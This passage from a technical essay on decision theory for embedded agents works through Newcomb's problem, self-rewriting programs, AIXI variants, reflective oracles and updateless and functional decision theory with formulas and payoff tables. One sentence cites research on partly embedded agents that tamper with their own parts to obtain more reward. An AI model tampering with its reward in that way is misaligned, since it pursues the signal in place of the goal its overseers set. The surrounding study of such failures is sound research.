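Now suppose the predictor reads the agent's original code before cycle 1. By the time the agent names its next program, the opaque box already contains $C$ dollars, where $C$ is either 0 or 1,000,000. A one-boxing program collects $C$ and a two-boxing program collects $C+1{,}000$, so a realistic agent that considers the contents fixed names the two-boxing program. The predictor can work this out from the original code, so it leaves the box empty.

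Rewriting its program is now only an indirect way for the agent to take one box or both. If the agent gives some weight to linked programs, in which its choice and the box's contents still match, the calculation for a single Newcomb choice applies again. The agent should choose the one-boxing program only if the linked programs have more than 0.1 per cent of the weight.

An agent may not know whether the predictor has read its code yet. Let $p$ be the probability that the reading is still to come, and suppose that the agent would otherwise take both boxes. Rewriting gains 999,000 dollars if the reading is still to come and loses 1,000 if it is over. The agent should rewrite itself when

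$$999{,}000\,p>1{,}000\,(1-p),$$

which simplifies to $p>0.001$. The threshold is the same as before because a reading that is still to come links the contents to the agent's choice. AIXI's formula would favour the one-boxing program at any $p$ above zero, since it would expect to take both boxes afterwards anyway and so would see no cost.

A hedonistic agent that can replace its utility function has no reason to care about the timing, because it can give itself the maximum utility without any money. A hedonistic agent that can change only its policy evaluates its options as an ignorant agent does.

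If the designers of the space-time embedded agent set its initial program before the predictor reads the code, the best initial program is one whose later behaviour ends in taking one box. The program doesn't need to rewrite itself, because the maximization over $\pi_1$ already accounts for the predictor. This resembles choosing a policy before the prediction is made.

If the predictor made its forecast earlier, by studying the designers, the equation can favor either a one-boxing or a two-boxing program, depending on $\rho$. If the initial program is evidence under $\rho$ about the world that produced it, a one-boxing program makes it more likely that the predictor foresaw such a program and filled the box. If the program is instead modeled as inserted from outside, the box's contents don't depend on it, and a two-boxing program earns 1,000 dollars more. Evidential and causal decision theory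 therefore disagree about which program the designers should choose.

### Does the most general model assume too little?

In his interview with Muehlhauser, Orseau described two objections to space-time embedded intelligence. One is that the model is so general that it loses the idea of an agent as something that receives inputs and produces outputs. Any block of bits could count as an agent, even if it isn't on a computer. The other is that the model is too difficult to use.

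Orseau answered the first objection by noting that the traditional framework also allows an agent that behaves like a stone, ignoring its inputs and always giving the same output. He also thought the blurred boundary was realistic, since an AI might copy itself or spread its parts across many computers and robots. To the second objection, he replied that the aim was to describe the real world more closely, and that any difficulty in using the description came from the real world itself.

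This is a good defence of the model as a description, but it doesn't help a designer much. Almost everything depends on $\rho$, which has to describe the whole relevant world, and Orseau and Ring admit they know far too little about it. They also concede that hiding the exchange of actions and observations makes it harder to reason about what an agent does. In Newcomb's problem, whether the equation favours a one-boxing program depends almost entirely on when the predictor reads the code and how $\rho$ treats the initial program, and someone has to specify both.

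The model also doesn't address how an agent should reason about itself. Orseau and Ring calculate the value of every possible initial program from outside and choose the best, whether or not that program reasons about itself. A designer can't carry out that calculation, and may want a program that can judge proposed rewrites on its own. The Gödel machine, which the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed, does this by rewriting its code only after proving that the change will increase its expected utility. Orseau liked the design but told Muehlhauser that it wasn't formal enough to show whether it works, and that searching for such proofs would be extremely slow.

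In *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, Fallenstein and Soares (2014) used a model similar to Orseau and Ring's to study agents that reason about their own future behaviour and accept a rewrite only if they find a proof about it. They found that the agents' reasoning system can easily be too strong or too weak. According to MIRI's summary, one simple approach lets an agent put off an important task forever, and another prevents it from justifying even obviously safe rewrites. The general model helped them find this problem only after they had added a rule for accepting rewrites.

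Other papers start with AIXI and embed it partly, rather than starting with a fully embedded agent. *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents* (Majha, Sarkar and Zagami, 2019) defines a range of these partly embedded agents and identifies ways they can tamper with their own parts to get more reward. Hibbard's *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption* adapts Hutter's equations so that an agent learns a model of how it calculates future values.

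The model that Everitt and colleagues use is another compromise. It supports the clear recommendation that designers should make an agent predict the effects of a modification and judge them by its current utility function. But the agent has to know in advance which of its actions will modify it and how. Everitt and colleagues consider letting the agent learn this an important next step.

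## Variants of AIXI that predict their own actions

The programs in AIXI's mixture take its actions as inputs and don't predict them. AIXI therefore can't represent that its own code produces both its choice and the predictor's forecast, and it plans as if nothing could alter its later choices. An obvious fix is to have the hypotheses predict the agent's actions as well as its percepts. Taking an action is then evidence for the hypotheses that predicted it better, just as receiving a percept is.

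Evidential decision theory (EDT) treats a single action as evidence. There are two ways to extend it to an agent that acts many times, because the agent can count either its next action or its whole plan as evidence.

### Evidence from the next action or from the whole policy

In their paper on causal and evidential decision theory, Everitt and colleagues extend both theories to agents that act over many cycles. Their agent has a model $\mu$ that gives a probability to every combination of hidden state, actions and percepts up to a final cycle $m$, so it includes beliefs about what the agent will do. As in the one-step case, the model must give every action a positive probability.

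Let $h$ be the history before cycle $t$. A value function gives the total utility the agent expects if it takes action $a_t$ after $h$ and then follows policy $\pi$. The three theories use different value functions:

$$\text{Action-evidential:}\quad V^{\pi}(h a_t)=\sum_{e_t}\mu(e_t\mid h a_t)\,\big[u(e_t)+V^{\pi}(h a_t e_t)\big]$$

$$\text{Policy-evidential:}\quad V^{\pi}(h a_t)=\sum_{e_t}\mu(e_t\mid h a_t,\pi_{t+1:m})\,\big[u(e_t)+V^{\pi}(h a_t e_t)\big]$$

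$$\text{Causal:}\quad V^{\pi}(h a_t)=\sum_{e_t}\mu(e_t\mid h,\mathrm{do}(a_t))\,\big[u(e_t)+V^{\pi}(h a_t e_t)\big]$$

Here $\pi_{t+1:m}$ means that the agent will follow $\pi$ from the next cycle to the last. An action-evidential agent conditions its beliefs about the hidden state on the action it is about to take. A policy-evidential agent also conditions them on everything it plans to do later, including its responses to situations that may never arise. A causal agent learns about the hidden state from its past actions, but not from the action it is considering. Everitt and colleagues prove that a causal agent would make the same predictions if it intervened on its whole policy instead of only its next action, so the causal theory has only one sequential form.

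All three theories require the policy to be time-consistent, meaning the agent would still choose each planned action when the time came. Without this requirement, a policy-evidential agent could make rain seem less likely by planning to do something very improbable if it rained. But if it did rain, the agent would usually have a better option, so the plan isn't time-consistent.

### Looking into the box and signing a contract

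In one of the paper's examples, the agent may look into the opaque box before it chooses. The predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, and the model gives equal prior probability to a full and an empty box. The values are in dollars:

| Policy | Action-evidential | Policy-evidential | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look, then take one box | 500,000 | 990,000 | 500,000 |
| Look, then take both | 501,000 | 11,000 | 501,000 |
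| Don't look, take one box | 990,000 | 990,000 | 500,000 |
| Don't look, take both | 11,000 | 11,000 | 501,000 |
| Look, take one box only if it is empty | 500,500 | 500,500 | 500,500 |
| Look, take one box only if it is full | 500,500 | 500,500 | 500,500 |

The causal agent takes both boxes and is indifferent to looking. Both evidential agents take one box and choose not to look. A policy-evidential agent gives the same value to looking and then taking one box, but this plan isn't time-consistent, because the agent would take both boxes once it had looked.

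Evidential agents therefore avoid free information. An action-evidential agent knows that it would take both boxes if it looked inside the closed box first, and it values that outcome at 501,000 dollars. It would pay up to 489,000 dollars to keep the box closed.

The contract example makes the causal agent pay instead. Before the prediction, the agent can spend 300,000 dollars on a contract that fines it 2,000 dollars for taking both boxes. The fine is larger than the 1,000 dollars in the transparent box, so a signer has good reason to take one box, and the predictor forecasts this:

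| Policy | Action-evidential | Policy-evidential | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign, take one box | 700,000 | 700,000 | 700,000 |
| Sign, take both | 699,000 | 699,000 | 699,000 |
| Don't sign, take one box | 990,000 | 990,000 | 500,000 |
| Don't sign, take both | 11,000 | 11,000 | 501,000 |

The evidential agents expect to take one box anyway, so they don't sign. The causal agent signs because the contract changes the prediction, much as an agent that can rewrite itself would install a one-boxing program before the predictor reads its code. It would sign at any price below 499,000 dollars, but would not sign if the prediction had already been made.

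### The kitten and the doctor

The two evidential theories disagree in a sequential version of the parasite example. In the one-step version, half of all agents have a parasite that reduces their utility by 10, and petting a kitten adds 1. Infected agents pet the kitten with probability 0.8 and healthy agents with probability 0.2. An evidential agent expects a utility of −7 from petting and −2 from not petting, so it doesn't pet the kitten, while a causal agent expects −4 and −5 respectively, so it does.

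In the sequential version, the agent can first pay a doctor 4 units to remove the parasite. If it doesn't, it meets a kitten with probability 0.2 if it is infected and with certainty if it is healthy. An action-evidential agent values skipping the doctor and not petting any kitten it meets at about −4.3, so it pays the doctor instead. A policy-evidential agent counts the fact that it wouldn't pet a kitten as evidence that it is healthy, even before it meets one. It therefore values the same plan at about −3.5 and skips the doctor.

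The policy-evidential result depends on how probable the model makes an action that has no effect. This is the second action of an infected agent that meets no kitten. The calculation gives the planned action a probability of one half, so conditioning on the policy halves the weight of this unlucky case. If the model made that action certain, the formula would value the plan at about −5.1, and the policy-evidential agent would go to the doctor too.

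### Joint AIXI

Everitt and colleagues assume that the agent is given its model $\mu$. Wyeth and Hutter define and analyse *Joint AIXI*, which learns its model instead. It applies Solomonoff's universal distribution to the whole history, so every hypothesis must predict the actions as well as the percepts. This formalizes the mistaken reading of AIXI in which programs print complete histories without any input.

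Let $\nu_i$ be a hypothesis with prior weight $w_i$, and let $\xi_U=\sum_i w_i\nu_i$ be the universal distribution. When joint AIXI considers action $a$ after history $h$, it predicts the next percept $e$ as follows:

$$\xi_U(e\mid h a)=\sum_i w_i(h a)\,\nu_i(e\mid h a),\qquad w_i(h a)=\frac{w_i\,\nu_i(h a)}{\xi_U(h a)}$$

The second equation shows how an action shifts the weights. A hypothesis gains weight if it gave the action a higher probability than the mixture did, and loses weight if it gave a lower one. In AIXI, only percepts shift the weights. Joint AIXI plans as AIXI does, choosing the best action in every later cycle, but it uses these predictions.

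A simple calculation shows what this does in Newcomb's problem. Suppose joint AIXI has two hypotheses about a single choice, and neither lets the action affect the box:

| Hypothesis | Weight before the choice | Probability of taking one box | Weight if it takes one box | Weight if it takes both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxing agent, full box | 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Two-boxing agent, empty box | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

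Joint AIXI expects 990,000 dollars from taking one box and 11,000 dollars from taking both. If AIXI had the same two boxes as environments, it would keep the weight of each at 0.5 and take both boxes. AIXI needs linked programs to take one box, but joint AIXI needs only hypotheses in which the contents and the action are correlated.

In general, joint AIXI takes one box when the probability of a full box is more than 0.001 higher given one-boxing than given two-boxing. It can take one box even when it expects to take both. If the first hypothesis in the table has a weight of only 0.001, joint AIXI still expects about $90,000 from taking one box, because an unlikely action is strong evidence for the hypothesis that predicted it.

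All of this depends on hypotheses that connect the agent to its environment. Wyeth and Hutter consider a mixture in which one program generates the actions, another generates the percepts, and the prior treats the two programs as independent. This mixture predicts percepts as AIXI does, up to a constant factor in the weights, and an action carries no evidence about the environment. The universal distribution also contains programs that generate actions and percepts together. If the environment includes a predictor that runs the agent's code, such a program could store the code once and use it for both the forecast and the action. An independent pair of programs would have to describe the forecast and the action separately.

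Joint AIXI has the same limits as an action-evidential agent. It takes both boxes once it can see inside them, which gives it a reason not to look. Wyeth and Hutter call its decision rule somewhat short-sighted, because the agent doesn't condition on the decisions it intends to make later.

They also describe an alternative that turns each joint hypothesis into an ordinary environment, mixes these environments, and updates their weights only on percepts. Up to a constant factor, this mixture gives every sequence of percepts at least as much probability as AIXI's mixture or joint AIXI's predictions do. They suggest that it gives some weight to both causal and evidential reasoning, but updates those weights by causal standards.

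### What joint AIXI may fail to learn

Joint AIXI must predict its own actions, but its hypotheses are all simpler, in the sense of computability, than the agent that chooses those actions. The true source of the actions may therefore be missing from its hypothesis class, in which case the usual learning guarantees don't apply. For this reason, Wyeth and Hutter study the worst case, where an adversary picks the actions.

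Wyeth and Hutter consider an environment in which each action is 0 or 1 and the percept is just a reward equal to the action. A person would work out this rule after a few cycles. AIXI's mixture contains a program that copies the action, so the probability the mixture assigns to the true percepts never falls below that program's weight. But they prove that for some sequence of actions, the probability joint AIXI's distribution assigns to the true percepts falls to zero as the history grows. Their proof uses an earlier theorem by Tor Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane that the universal distribution can keep failing to predict every second bit of a sequence, even when each of these bits repeats the one before it.

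The result changes if the distribution is normalised. The universal distribution leaves some probability for programs that stop without printing another symbol. Normalising it means dividing the probability of each possible next symbol by their total, so that they add up to one:

$$\hat{\xi}_U(x\mid h)=\frac{\xi_U(x\mid h)}{\sum_{x'}\xi_U(x'\mid h)}$$

Wyeth and Hutter show that the normalised distribution eventually predicts the percepts of any deterministic environment in AIXI's class that never stops, however the actions are chosen. In the copying example, this means that the original distribution keeps assigning a noticeable probability to receiving no further percept, which AIXI's formula would treat as death, rather than to receiving the wrong reward.

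The negative theorem doesn't show that joint AIXI would fail. The damaging sequence of actions can't be computable, whereas an agent that had learned the copying rule would choose 1 in every cycle, which the universal distribution easily predicts. Nobody has proved whether joint AIXI ever chooses actions that mislead it. It is also unknown how quickly the agent would learn, and whether the positive theorem extends to environments with chance events, which Wyeth and Hutter consider unlikely.

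### Reflective oracles

Joint AIXI would be better justified if its hypothesis class contained the agent itself. But adding the agent to the class changes its mixture, which can change its choices, so the added agent may no longer match the one using the class. A solution has to be a fixed point, meaning a class rich enough to contain the agents that use it.

Reflective oracles, which Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced in 2015, provide such a fixed point. An oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no program could answer. An ordinary oracle can't reliably answer questions about programs that consult it, because a program could query the oracle about its own output and then output the opposite. A reflective oracle avoids this contradiction by sometimes answering at random.

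Each question is whether a program that uses the same oracle will output 1 with probability greater than some number $q$. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is greater than $q$ and no if it is smaller. If the probability is exactly $q$, the oracle may answer randomly.

Suppose a contrary program queries the oracle about whether the program will output 1 with probability greater than one half. It outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. An oracle that always gave the same answer would be wrong, because the program would never output 1 if the answer were always yes and would always output 1 if it were always no. But if the oracle answers yes half of the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly one half. The rule allows a random answer in that case, so the oracle and the program are consistent.

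Death in Damascus works the same way. Suppose Death asks the oracle which city the agent will probably visit, and the agent asks which city offers the higher expected reward. The consistent solution is for both to pick either city with probability one half. The agent then receives 5 on average, whereas AIXI would receive nothing.

### Reflective AIXI

Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor used this device to define *reflective AIXI*. Its hypothesis class contains every environment that a program with access to a reflective oracle can generate. The agent queries the oracle to compare its actions, and the oracle breaks ties at random, so a program with access to the same oracle can compute the agent. The class therefore includes environments that contain a second reflective AIXI or a predictor that simulates the agent.

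Wyeth and Hutter think highly of this approach and suggest that researchers may have underrated it. Some reflective oracles are limit computable, which gives reflective AIXI a better computability result than anyone has shown for AIXI. The agent still has unbounded computing power, which they mention as a serious limitation because it isn't clear how such an agent would treat its own improvement.

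Reflective AIXI can represent the predictor, but this doesn't make it take one box. Its environments still receive the agent's actions as inputs, and a program that describes the predictor correctly computes the forecast from a copy of the agent's policy, without using the action it receives. If this program has all the weight, the agent treats the boxes' contents as fixed and takes both boxes. The simulated agent does the same, so the opaque box is empty. This is an inference from the definition, not a published theorem. Reflective oracles therefore remove the obstacle of computability but leave open how the agent should use its model of the predictor.

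### Self-AIXI and the problem of trusting oneself

*Self-AIXI*, which Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023, predicts its own actions for a different purpose. It has one mixture $\xi$ over environments and a separate mixture $\zeta$ over the policies it might be following. It chooses the action

$$\pi_S(h)=\arg\max_a Q_{\xi^{\zeta}}(h,a),$$

where $Q_{\xi^{\zeta}}(h,a)$ is the reward it expects if it takes $a$ now and then behaves as $\zeta$ predicts. AIXI assumes that it will make the best choice in every later cycle, but Self-AIXI makes the best choice only now and forecasts the rest.

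Each choice in the agent's history was therefore a small improvement on its forecast. As $\zeta$ learns this pattern, it predicts further improvements, and planning one step ahead comes to have the effect of planning further ahead. Catt and colleagues prove that Self-AIXI's behaviour converges to AIXI's under certain assumptions.

Two of these assumptions cause difficulties. The first requires the agent's own policy to be in the class it uses to predict itself, and Catt and colleagues gave no example of such a class. Wyeth and colleagues, and Meulemans and colleagues, have since used reflective oracles to provide one. The second limits how badly the agent may misjudge its behaviour after actions it doesn't normally take. Wyeth objects that this condition essentially assumes the conclusion. Meulemans and colleagues report that a version of it fails for Solomonoff-style mixtures, but they don't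 need it if the agent plans further ahead as time goes on.

Wyeth illustrates the difficulty with an agent that wants to move from one island to another. It is an excellent swimmer, but after jumping in it could also choose to sink. Suppose staying is worth 5, reaching the other island 10 and drowning 0. AIXI jumps, because it assumes that it will then swim. Self-AIXI jumps only if it thinks it is more than 50 per cent likely to swim. Otherwise it stays on the first island and never finds out that it would have swum.

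The same caution is useful when the doubts are justified. In the robot and fire example, an agent that predicts its later actions and has learned how heat affects its chip would stay away from the fire. Wyeth concludes that agents seem to face inherent trade-offs between trusting their plans and being able to learn that something may interfere with them.

### Self-reflective AIXI

Self-AIXI updates its beliefs about environments only on percepts and its beliefs about policies only on actions. Wyeth's *self-reflective AIXI* combines its one-step planning with joint AIXI's single distribution over actions and percepts. A reflective oracle makes the result well behaved:

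$$\pi_S(h)\in\arg\max_a\;\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\Big[\sum_{i\ge t}\gamma_i r_i\;\Big|\;h a\Big]$$

Here $\xi$ is a universal mixture of programs that use the oracle, $r_i$ is the reward in cycle $i$ and $\gamma_i$ is the weight of that reward. A program with the same oracle can compute $\pi_S$, so the agent's hypothesis class includes its behaviour. If the class also includes the environment, the agent's predictions converge to the truth along the history it experiences.

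The variants differ as follows:

| Agent | Its actions are evidence about the world | How it treats its later actions | Its class can contain the agent itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIXI | No | Assumes the best choice | No |
| Joint AIXI | Yes | Assumes the best choice | No |
| Reflective AIXI | No | Assumes the best choice | Yes |
| Self-AIXI | No | Forecasts them | With a reflective oracle |
| Self-reflective AIXI | Yes | Forecasts them | Yes |

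Self-AIXI and self-reflective AIXI differ less than they appear to. Wyeth shows that when both use all programs with access to a reflective oracle, Self-AIXI's pair of mixtures and self-reflective AIXI's single mixture agree up to a constant factor. Either agent can learn what the other assumes at the start. The choice between them affects which hypotheses start with more weight, and therefore how much evidence the agent needs.

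Self-reflective AIXI can also learn that something corrupts its actions. It predicts the actions that occur, so it doesn't have to recompute its past choices. Wyeth gives conditions under which its estimates become accurate, including that every action has a fixed chance of happening by accident. The agent still fails if something always swaps two actions, because it selects the one whose result it wants and gets the other.

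Wyeth also tried to prove that self-reflective AIXI behaves nearly optimally if it is confident enough that it is and will remain an agent of this kind. He has since marked this theorem as broken. The proof assumes that the agent's value estimates are accurate enough for actions it wouldn't take, but these estimates can be too low. He thinks a special kind of reflective oracle might repair the result, but doubts that the theorem is true as stated.

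The island example suggests why high confidence isn't enough. Suppose the agent is 99.9 per cent sure that it is working properly, and that a properly working agent never jumps. When it considers jumping, it conditions on an action it would almost never take unless it were malfunctioning. The 0.1 per cent chance of a malfunction can therefore dominate its forecast, and a malfunctioning agent may well sink.

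### Play between similar agents

Meulemans and colleagues developed a similar approach for settings with several agents. Their *embedded Bayesian agents* form beliefs about "universes", each a single rule that generates both the agent's actions and its percepts. The agent updates these beliefs on its actions as well as its percepts, and chooses actions by the action-evidential rule. The strongest version assumes it will make the best choice in every later cycle, while others plan a fixed number of steps ahead and predict their own behaviour after that.

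They measure how strongly an agent's beliefs connect it to its environment. Suppose a universe $\lambda$ consists of the policy $\pi$ and the environment $\nu$, and the prior gives them the weights $w(\lambda)$, $w(\pi)$ and $w(\nu)$. The degree of "functional similarity" is

$$S(\lambda,w)=\log\frac{w(\lambda)}{w(\nu)\,w(\pi)}.$$

In Newcomb's problem, suppose the agent thinks it is equally likely to be a one-boxer with a full box or a two-boxer with an empty one. Each of these universes has a weight of 1/2, but the separate weights of the action and the box's contents multiply to 1/4, so $S$ is one bit. If $S$ is zero for every universe, then under mild conditions the agent behaves exactly like one that treats itself as separate from its environment. Meulemans and colleagues prove that a Solomonoff-style prior always contains some positive connection between agent and environment on average,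 because a universe has a shorter description when its parts resemble each other.

Building universal agents on this basis requires a hypothesis class that includes the agents themselves. The paper shows that reflective oracles can provide one, and also constructs an alternative, the *Reflective Universal Inductor*, a universal predictor that the programs in its own hypothesis class can consult. It can therefore make consistent predictions about a world whose inhabitants use it to predict each other.

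The main example is a repeated prisoner's dilemma between two identical agents that don't know they are identical. Each agent gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. The agents care only about the current round, so neither cooperates to gain a later reward.

Each agent assigns prior probability $\alpha$ to the other being an exact copy and $1-\alpha$ to the other's policy being drawn independently from a set of possible policies. Let $m_k$ be the prior probability that a policy from this set defects in each of the first $k$ rounds if its opponent does too. After $k$ rounds of mutual defection, the copy hypothesis has weight proportional to $\alpha m_k$, and the independent hypothesis has weight proportional to $(1-\alpha)m_k^2$, because it requires two separate policies to defect.

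Cooperating is worth 1 more than defecting if the other player is a copy, and 1 less if it is independent. The agent therefore cooperates once the copy hypothesis is more likely than not, which happens when

$$\alpha>\frac{m_k}{1+m_k}.$$

Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.3, and $m_k$ is 1 before the first round, 0.6 after one round and 0.4 after two. The threshold falls from 0.5 to 0.375 and then to about 0.29, which is below $\alpha$. Both agents defect twice, take their identical moves as evidence that they are copies, and cooperate from the third round on. If $\alpha$ is too small, they defect forever. Meulemans and colleagues argue for a large $\alpha$, because the description of a universe with two identical agents is about half as long as that of one with two different agents of similar complexity.

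The example also shows that an agent's actions reveal little about its reasoning. Meulemans and colleagues have a decoupled agent, which treats itself as separate from its environment, assign a weight of $\alpha$ to an environment that copies its move. This agent starts to cooperate under the same kind of condition, but it believes that its cooperation causes the other player to cooperate, whereas the embedded agent treats its own cooperation as evidence that the other player will cooperate. The copying environment is a linked program of the kind that leads AIXI to take one box. The two agents differ mainly in that the decoupled agent's weight is harder to justify, because the copying environment misdescribes a game in which both players move independently.

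For repeated games in which everyone sees all past moves and knows their own payoffs, Meulemans and colleagues prove a convergence theorem. If each agent's class of possible universes contains the actual one, and each agent gives every history a positive probability, the agents approach a "subjective embedded equilibrium", in which each agent makes its best choice given its beliefs, and those beliefs correctly predict what happens. If all the agents also have the same beliefs about universes, play approaches an "embedded equilibrium", in which they share a method for judging actions that nobody takes. Mutual cooperation between copies can be such an equilibrium, although it isn't a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain by changing only its own move.

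In more general settings, where agents also have to learn their rewards, the result is much weaker. Meulemans and colleagues prove that any deterministic policies can form a subjective equilibrium if the agents have suitable beliefs. For example, an agent may be convinced that any change in its behaviour would be a disaster, and never test this belief.

### An agent that knows what it will do

All the evidential agents need some uncertainty about their own actions, which an agent might lose by reading its own source code. Demski and Garrabrant discuss this danger using the five-and-ten problem, in which an agent must choose between a five-dollar and a ten-dollar bill.

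Suppose an agent that knows its own code must choose between $5 and $10, and looks for proofs about the consequences of its choice. It might find a proof that it gets $5 if it takes the $5 and nothing if it takes the $10. It would then take the $5, which makes the claim about the $10 true, because in logic "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false. Löb's theorem, a result about systems that reason about their own proofs, shows that the agent can find such a proof.

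An agent that uses probabilities risks dividing by zero instead. Wyeth replies that this can't happen to self-reflective AIXI, because its mixture gives every finite history a nonzero probability. Meulemans and colleagues impose the same condition on their agents and note that including one completely random universe in the class is enough to satisfy it. But Wyeth regards the effect of probabilities very close to zero as an open problem.

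A worked example shows why a positive probability may not be enough. The agent has read its code and is almost sure that it will take the five:

| Hypothesis | Weight | Probability of taking the ten | Reward for taking the ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| The code works as the agent read it | 0.999 | One in a billion | 10 |
| A fault makes it choose at random and lose the money | 0.001 | One half | 0 |

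If the agent considers taking the ten, the fault becomes about 500,000 times as likely as working code. It expects a small fraction of a cent from the ten and about 5 dollars from the five, so it takes the five. No division by zero occurs, and the agent's belief about itself is correct. The agent would take the ten only if working code did so with a probability of at least about 1 in 2,000. Occasional random choices would help if the agent knew they were harmless, because taking the ten would then no longer suggest a fault.

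Self-knowledge also affects Newcomb's problem, but differently. The following calculation is an inference, not a published result. Suppose the agent has read its code and is almost sure what it will do. If it does something else, either it misread the code or a fault changed its action after the predictor had read the code. Let $r$ be the probability that it acts unexpectedly because it misread the code, and $f$ the probability that it does so because of a fault. Both are very small, and the predictor never misreads the code.

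Suppose first that the agent expects to take both boxes. Taking one box would mean a full box if the agent had misread its code, and an empty one if there were a fault. One box is therefore worth $1{,}000{,}000\,r/(r+f)$ dollars, and both are worth about 1,000. If the agent expects to take one box instead, that choice is worth about 1,000,000 dollars. Taking both would mean an empty opaque box after a misreading and a full one after a fault, so it is worth $1{,}000{,}000\,f/(r+f)+1{,}000$. In either case, the agent takes one box when

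$$\frac{r}{r+f}>0.001.$$

The agent's choice depends on how it would explain an unexpected action of its own, whereas in the five-and-ten problem it depends on what the agent expects itself to do. If misreadings of its code account for more than one in a thousand of the ways it could act unexpectedly, it takes one box. As it reads its code more reliably, $r$ falls but faults remain possible, so an agent that became sure enough of its reading would take both boxes.

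## Choosing a policy before the prediction is made

An evidential agent that reads its own code reliably may stop taking one box, because a surprising action would then suggest a fault instead of a different prediction. Policy selection avoids this problem by having the agent compare whole policies instead of single actions. The agent rates each policy by the reward an agent with that policy would receive, so it doesn't have to work out what an unlikely action would reveal about itself.

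Let $\mu(e\mid h,a,\pi)$ be a policy-dependent environment and $h_t$ the history before cycle $t$. For policies without randomness, the rule is

$$\pi^*:=\arg\max_{\pi}\sum_{e_{1:m}}[r_1+\cdots+r_m]\prod_{t=1}^{m}\mu\big(e_t\mid h_t,\pi(h_t),\pi\big)$$

The environment $\mu$ depends on the action $\pi(h_t)$ and also on the whole policy $\pi$, because a predictor may have read the policy. Hutter's policy-searching version of AIXI gains nothing from its search, because its environments don't depend on the policy as a whole.

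### Payoffs with opaque and visible boxes

With opaque boxes, the agent has two deterministic policies. With visible boxes it has four, because it can respond differently to a full box and an empty one. The predictor fills a visible box if it predicts that the agent would take only that box if it saw that it was full.

MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) explain in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* that the predictor must forecast how the agent would respond to a full box. If it simply forecast "one box" or "both boxes", an agent could make every forecast wrong by taking one box when it saw an empty box and both when it saw a full one. A forecast conditional on seeing a full box can't lead to this contradiction.

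The expected payoffs in dollars are:

| Boxes | Policy | Perfect predictor | Predictor right 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque | One box | 1,000,000 | 990,000 |
| Opaque | Both boxes | 1,000 | 11,000 |
| Visible | One box whatever it sees | 1,000,000 | 990,000 |
| Visible | One box if full, both if empty | 1,000,000 | 990,010 |
| Visible | Both if full, one box if empty | 0 | 10,010 |
| Visible | Both boxes whatever it sees | 1,000 | 11,000 |

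When the agent can see what is in the boxes and the predictor is fallible, the best policy is to take one box if the million is there and both boxes if it isn't. This earns ten dollars more on average than always taking one box, because the agent collects the 1,000 dollars in the 1 per cent of cases where the predictor errs. With a perfect predictor the two policies tie, since neither agent ever sees an empty box. AIXI takes both boxes when it can see their contents, so it gets the payoffs in the last row.

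With visible boxes, the predictor only has to be right more than about 50.03 per cent of the time for the best policy to beat always taking both.

MacDermott and colleagues connect these figures to commitment. Before the prediction is made, even a causal or evidential agent would commit to taking one box when it sees the million, if it had a way to bind itself. An agent that acts as it would have wanted to commit itself to act earns the same amount without needing a way to bind itself.

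### Updateless and functional decision theory

Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory in 2009. It is called updateless because the agent doesn't update its beliefs on its observations before it rates its policies. Its policy can still prescribe different actions for different observations. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares later proposed functional decision theory (FDT), in which an agent chooses how it wants every instance of its decision procedure to behave.

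MacDermott and colleagues express these ideas with causal graphs that contain a decision $D$ and, separately, the decision rule $\tilde D$ that produces it. In Newcomb's problem, the forecast depends on the rule. If $U$ is the agent's utility, causal decision theory (CDT) and FDT rate their options as follows:

$$\text{CDT:}\quad \mathbb{E}\big[U\mid \mathrm{do}(D=d),\,\text{observations}\big]$$

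$$\text{FDT:}\quad \mathbb{E}\big[U\mid \mathrm{do}(\tilde D=\tilde d)\big]$$

FDT differs from CDT in two ways. It intervenes on the rule without taking the observations into account, and it uses a different notion of what an intervention affects. MacDermott and colleagues separate the two changes, which gives six theories:

| Theory | Opaque boxes | Visible boxes | Prisoner's dilemma against a copy |
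|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential | One box | Both | Cooperate |
| Causal | Both | Both | Defect |
| FDT with updating | One box | Both | Cooperate |
| Updateless evidential | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| Updateless causal | One box | One box | Defect |
| FDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |

When the boxes' contents are visible, a theory takes only one box if it ignores what it observes. An updateless causal agent also takes one box, because changing its policy changes what the predictor finds. It still defects against its copy in the prisoner's dilemma, because physically changing one machine doesn't change the other. An FDT agent instead considers what would happen if the shared source code computed something else wherever it runs, so both players' choices change together.

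The theories also require different knowledge. Somebody could in principle learn what updateless CDT requires by assigning decision rules at random to many similar agents and recording what each earns. Updateless evidential theory requires only the observed correlation between rules and payoffs. FDT requires knowing how the world would look if a piece of code computed a different result, and MacDermott and colleagues concede that nobody can yet say how an agent could find this out, even in principle. They think updateless evidential theory is probably an adequate substitute for FDT.

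AIXI does not know which parts of the world depend on its policy, and its hypotheses cannot represent this. They are programs that receive the agent's actions as input, without identifying which parts of the simulated world depend on its policy. A designer could give each program the text of the policy as an extra input, but AIXI's own policy has no finite program text. Even a computable agent would have trouble learning which of these hypotheses is correct, because it follows only one policy in its life. If two programs differ only in how they would treat agents with other policies, the agent can never tell from its percepts which one is correct.

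Updatelessness can lead an agent to accept a certain loss, as it does in a problem called counterfactual mugging. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks the agent for 100 dollars. If it lands heads, the predictor pays the agent a prize, say 10,000 dollars, but only if the agent would have paid after tails. A policy of paying is worth 4,950 dollars on average and a policy of refusing is worth nothing, so an updateless agent pays even when it can see that the coin landed tails and that it will get nothing in return. Evidential and causal agents refuse in that situation.

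### A set of ordinary environments

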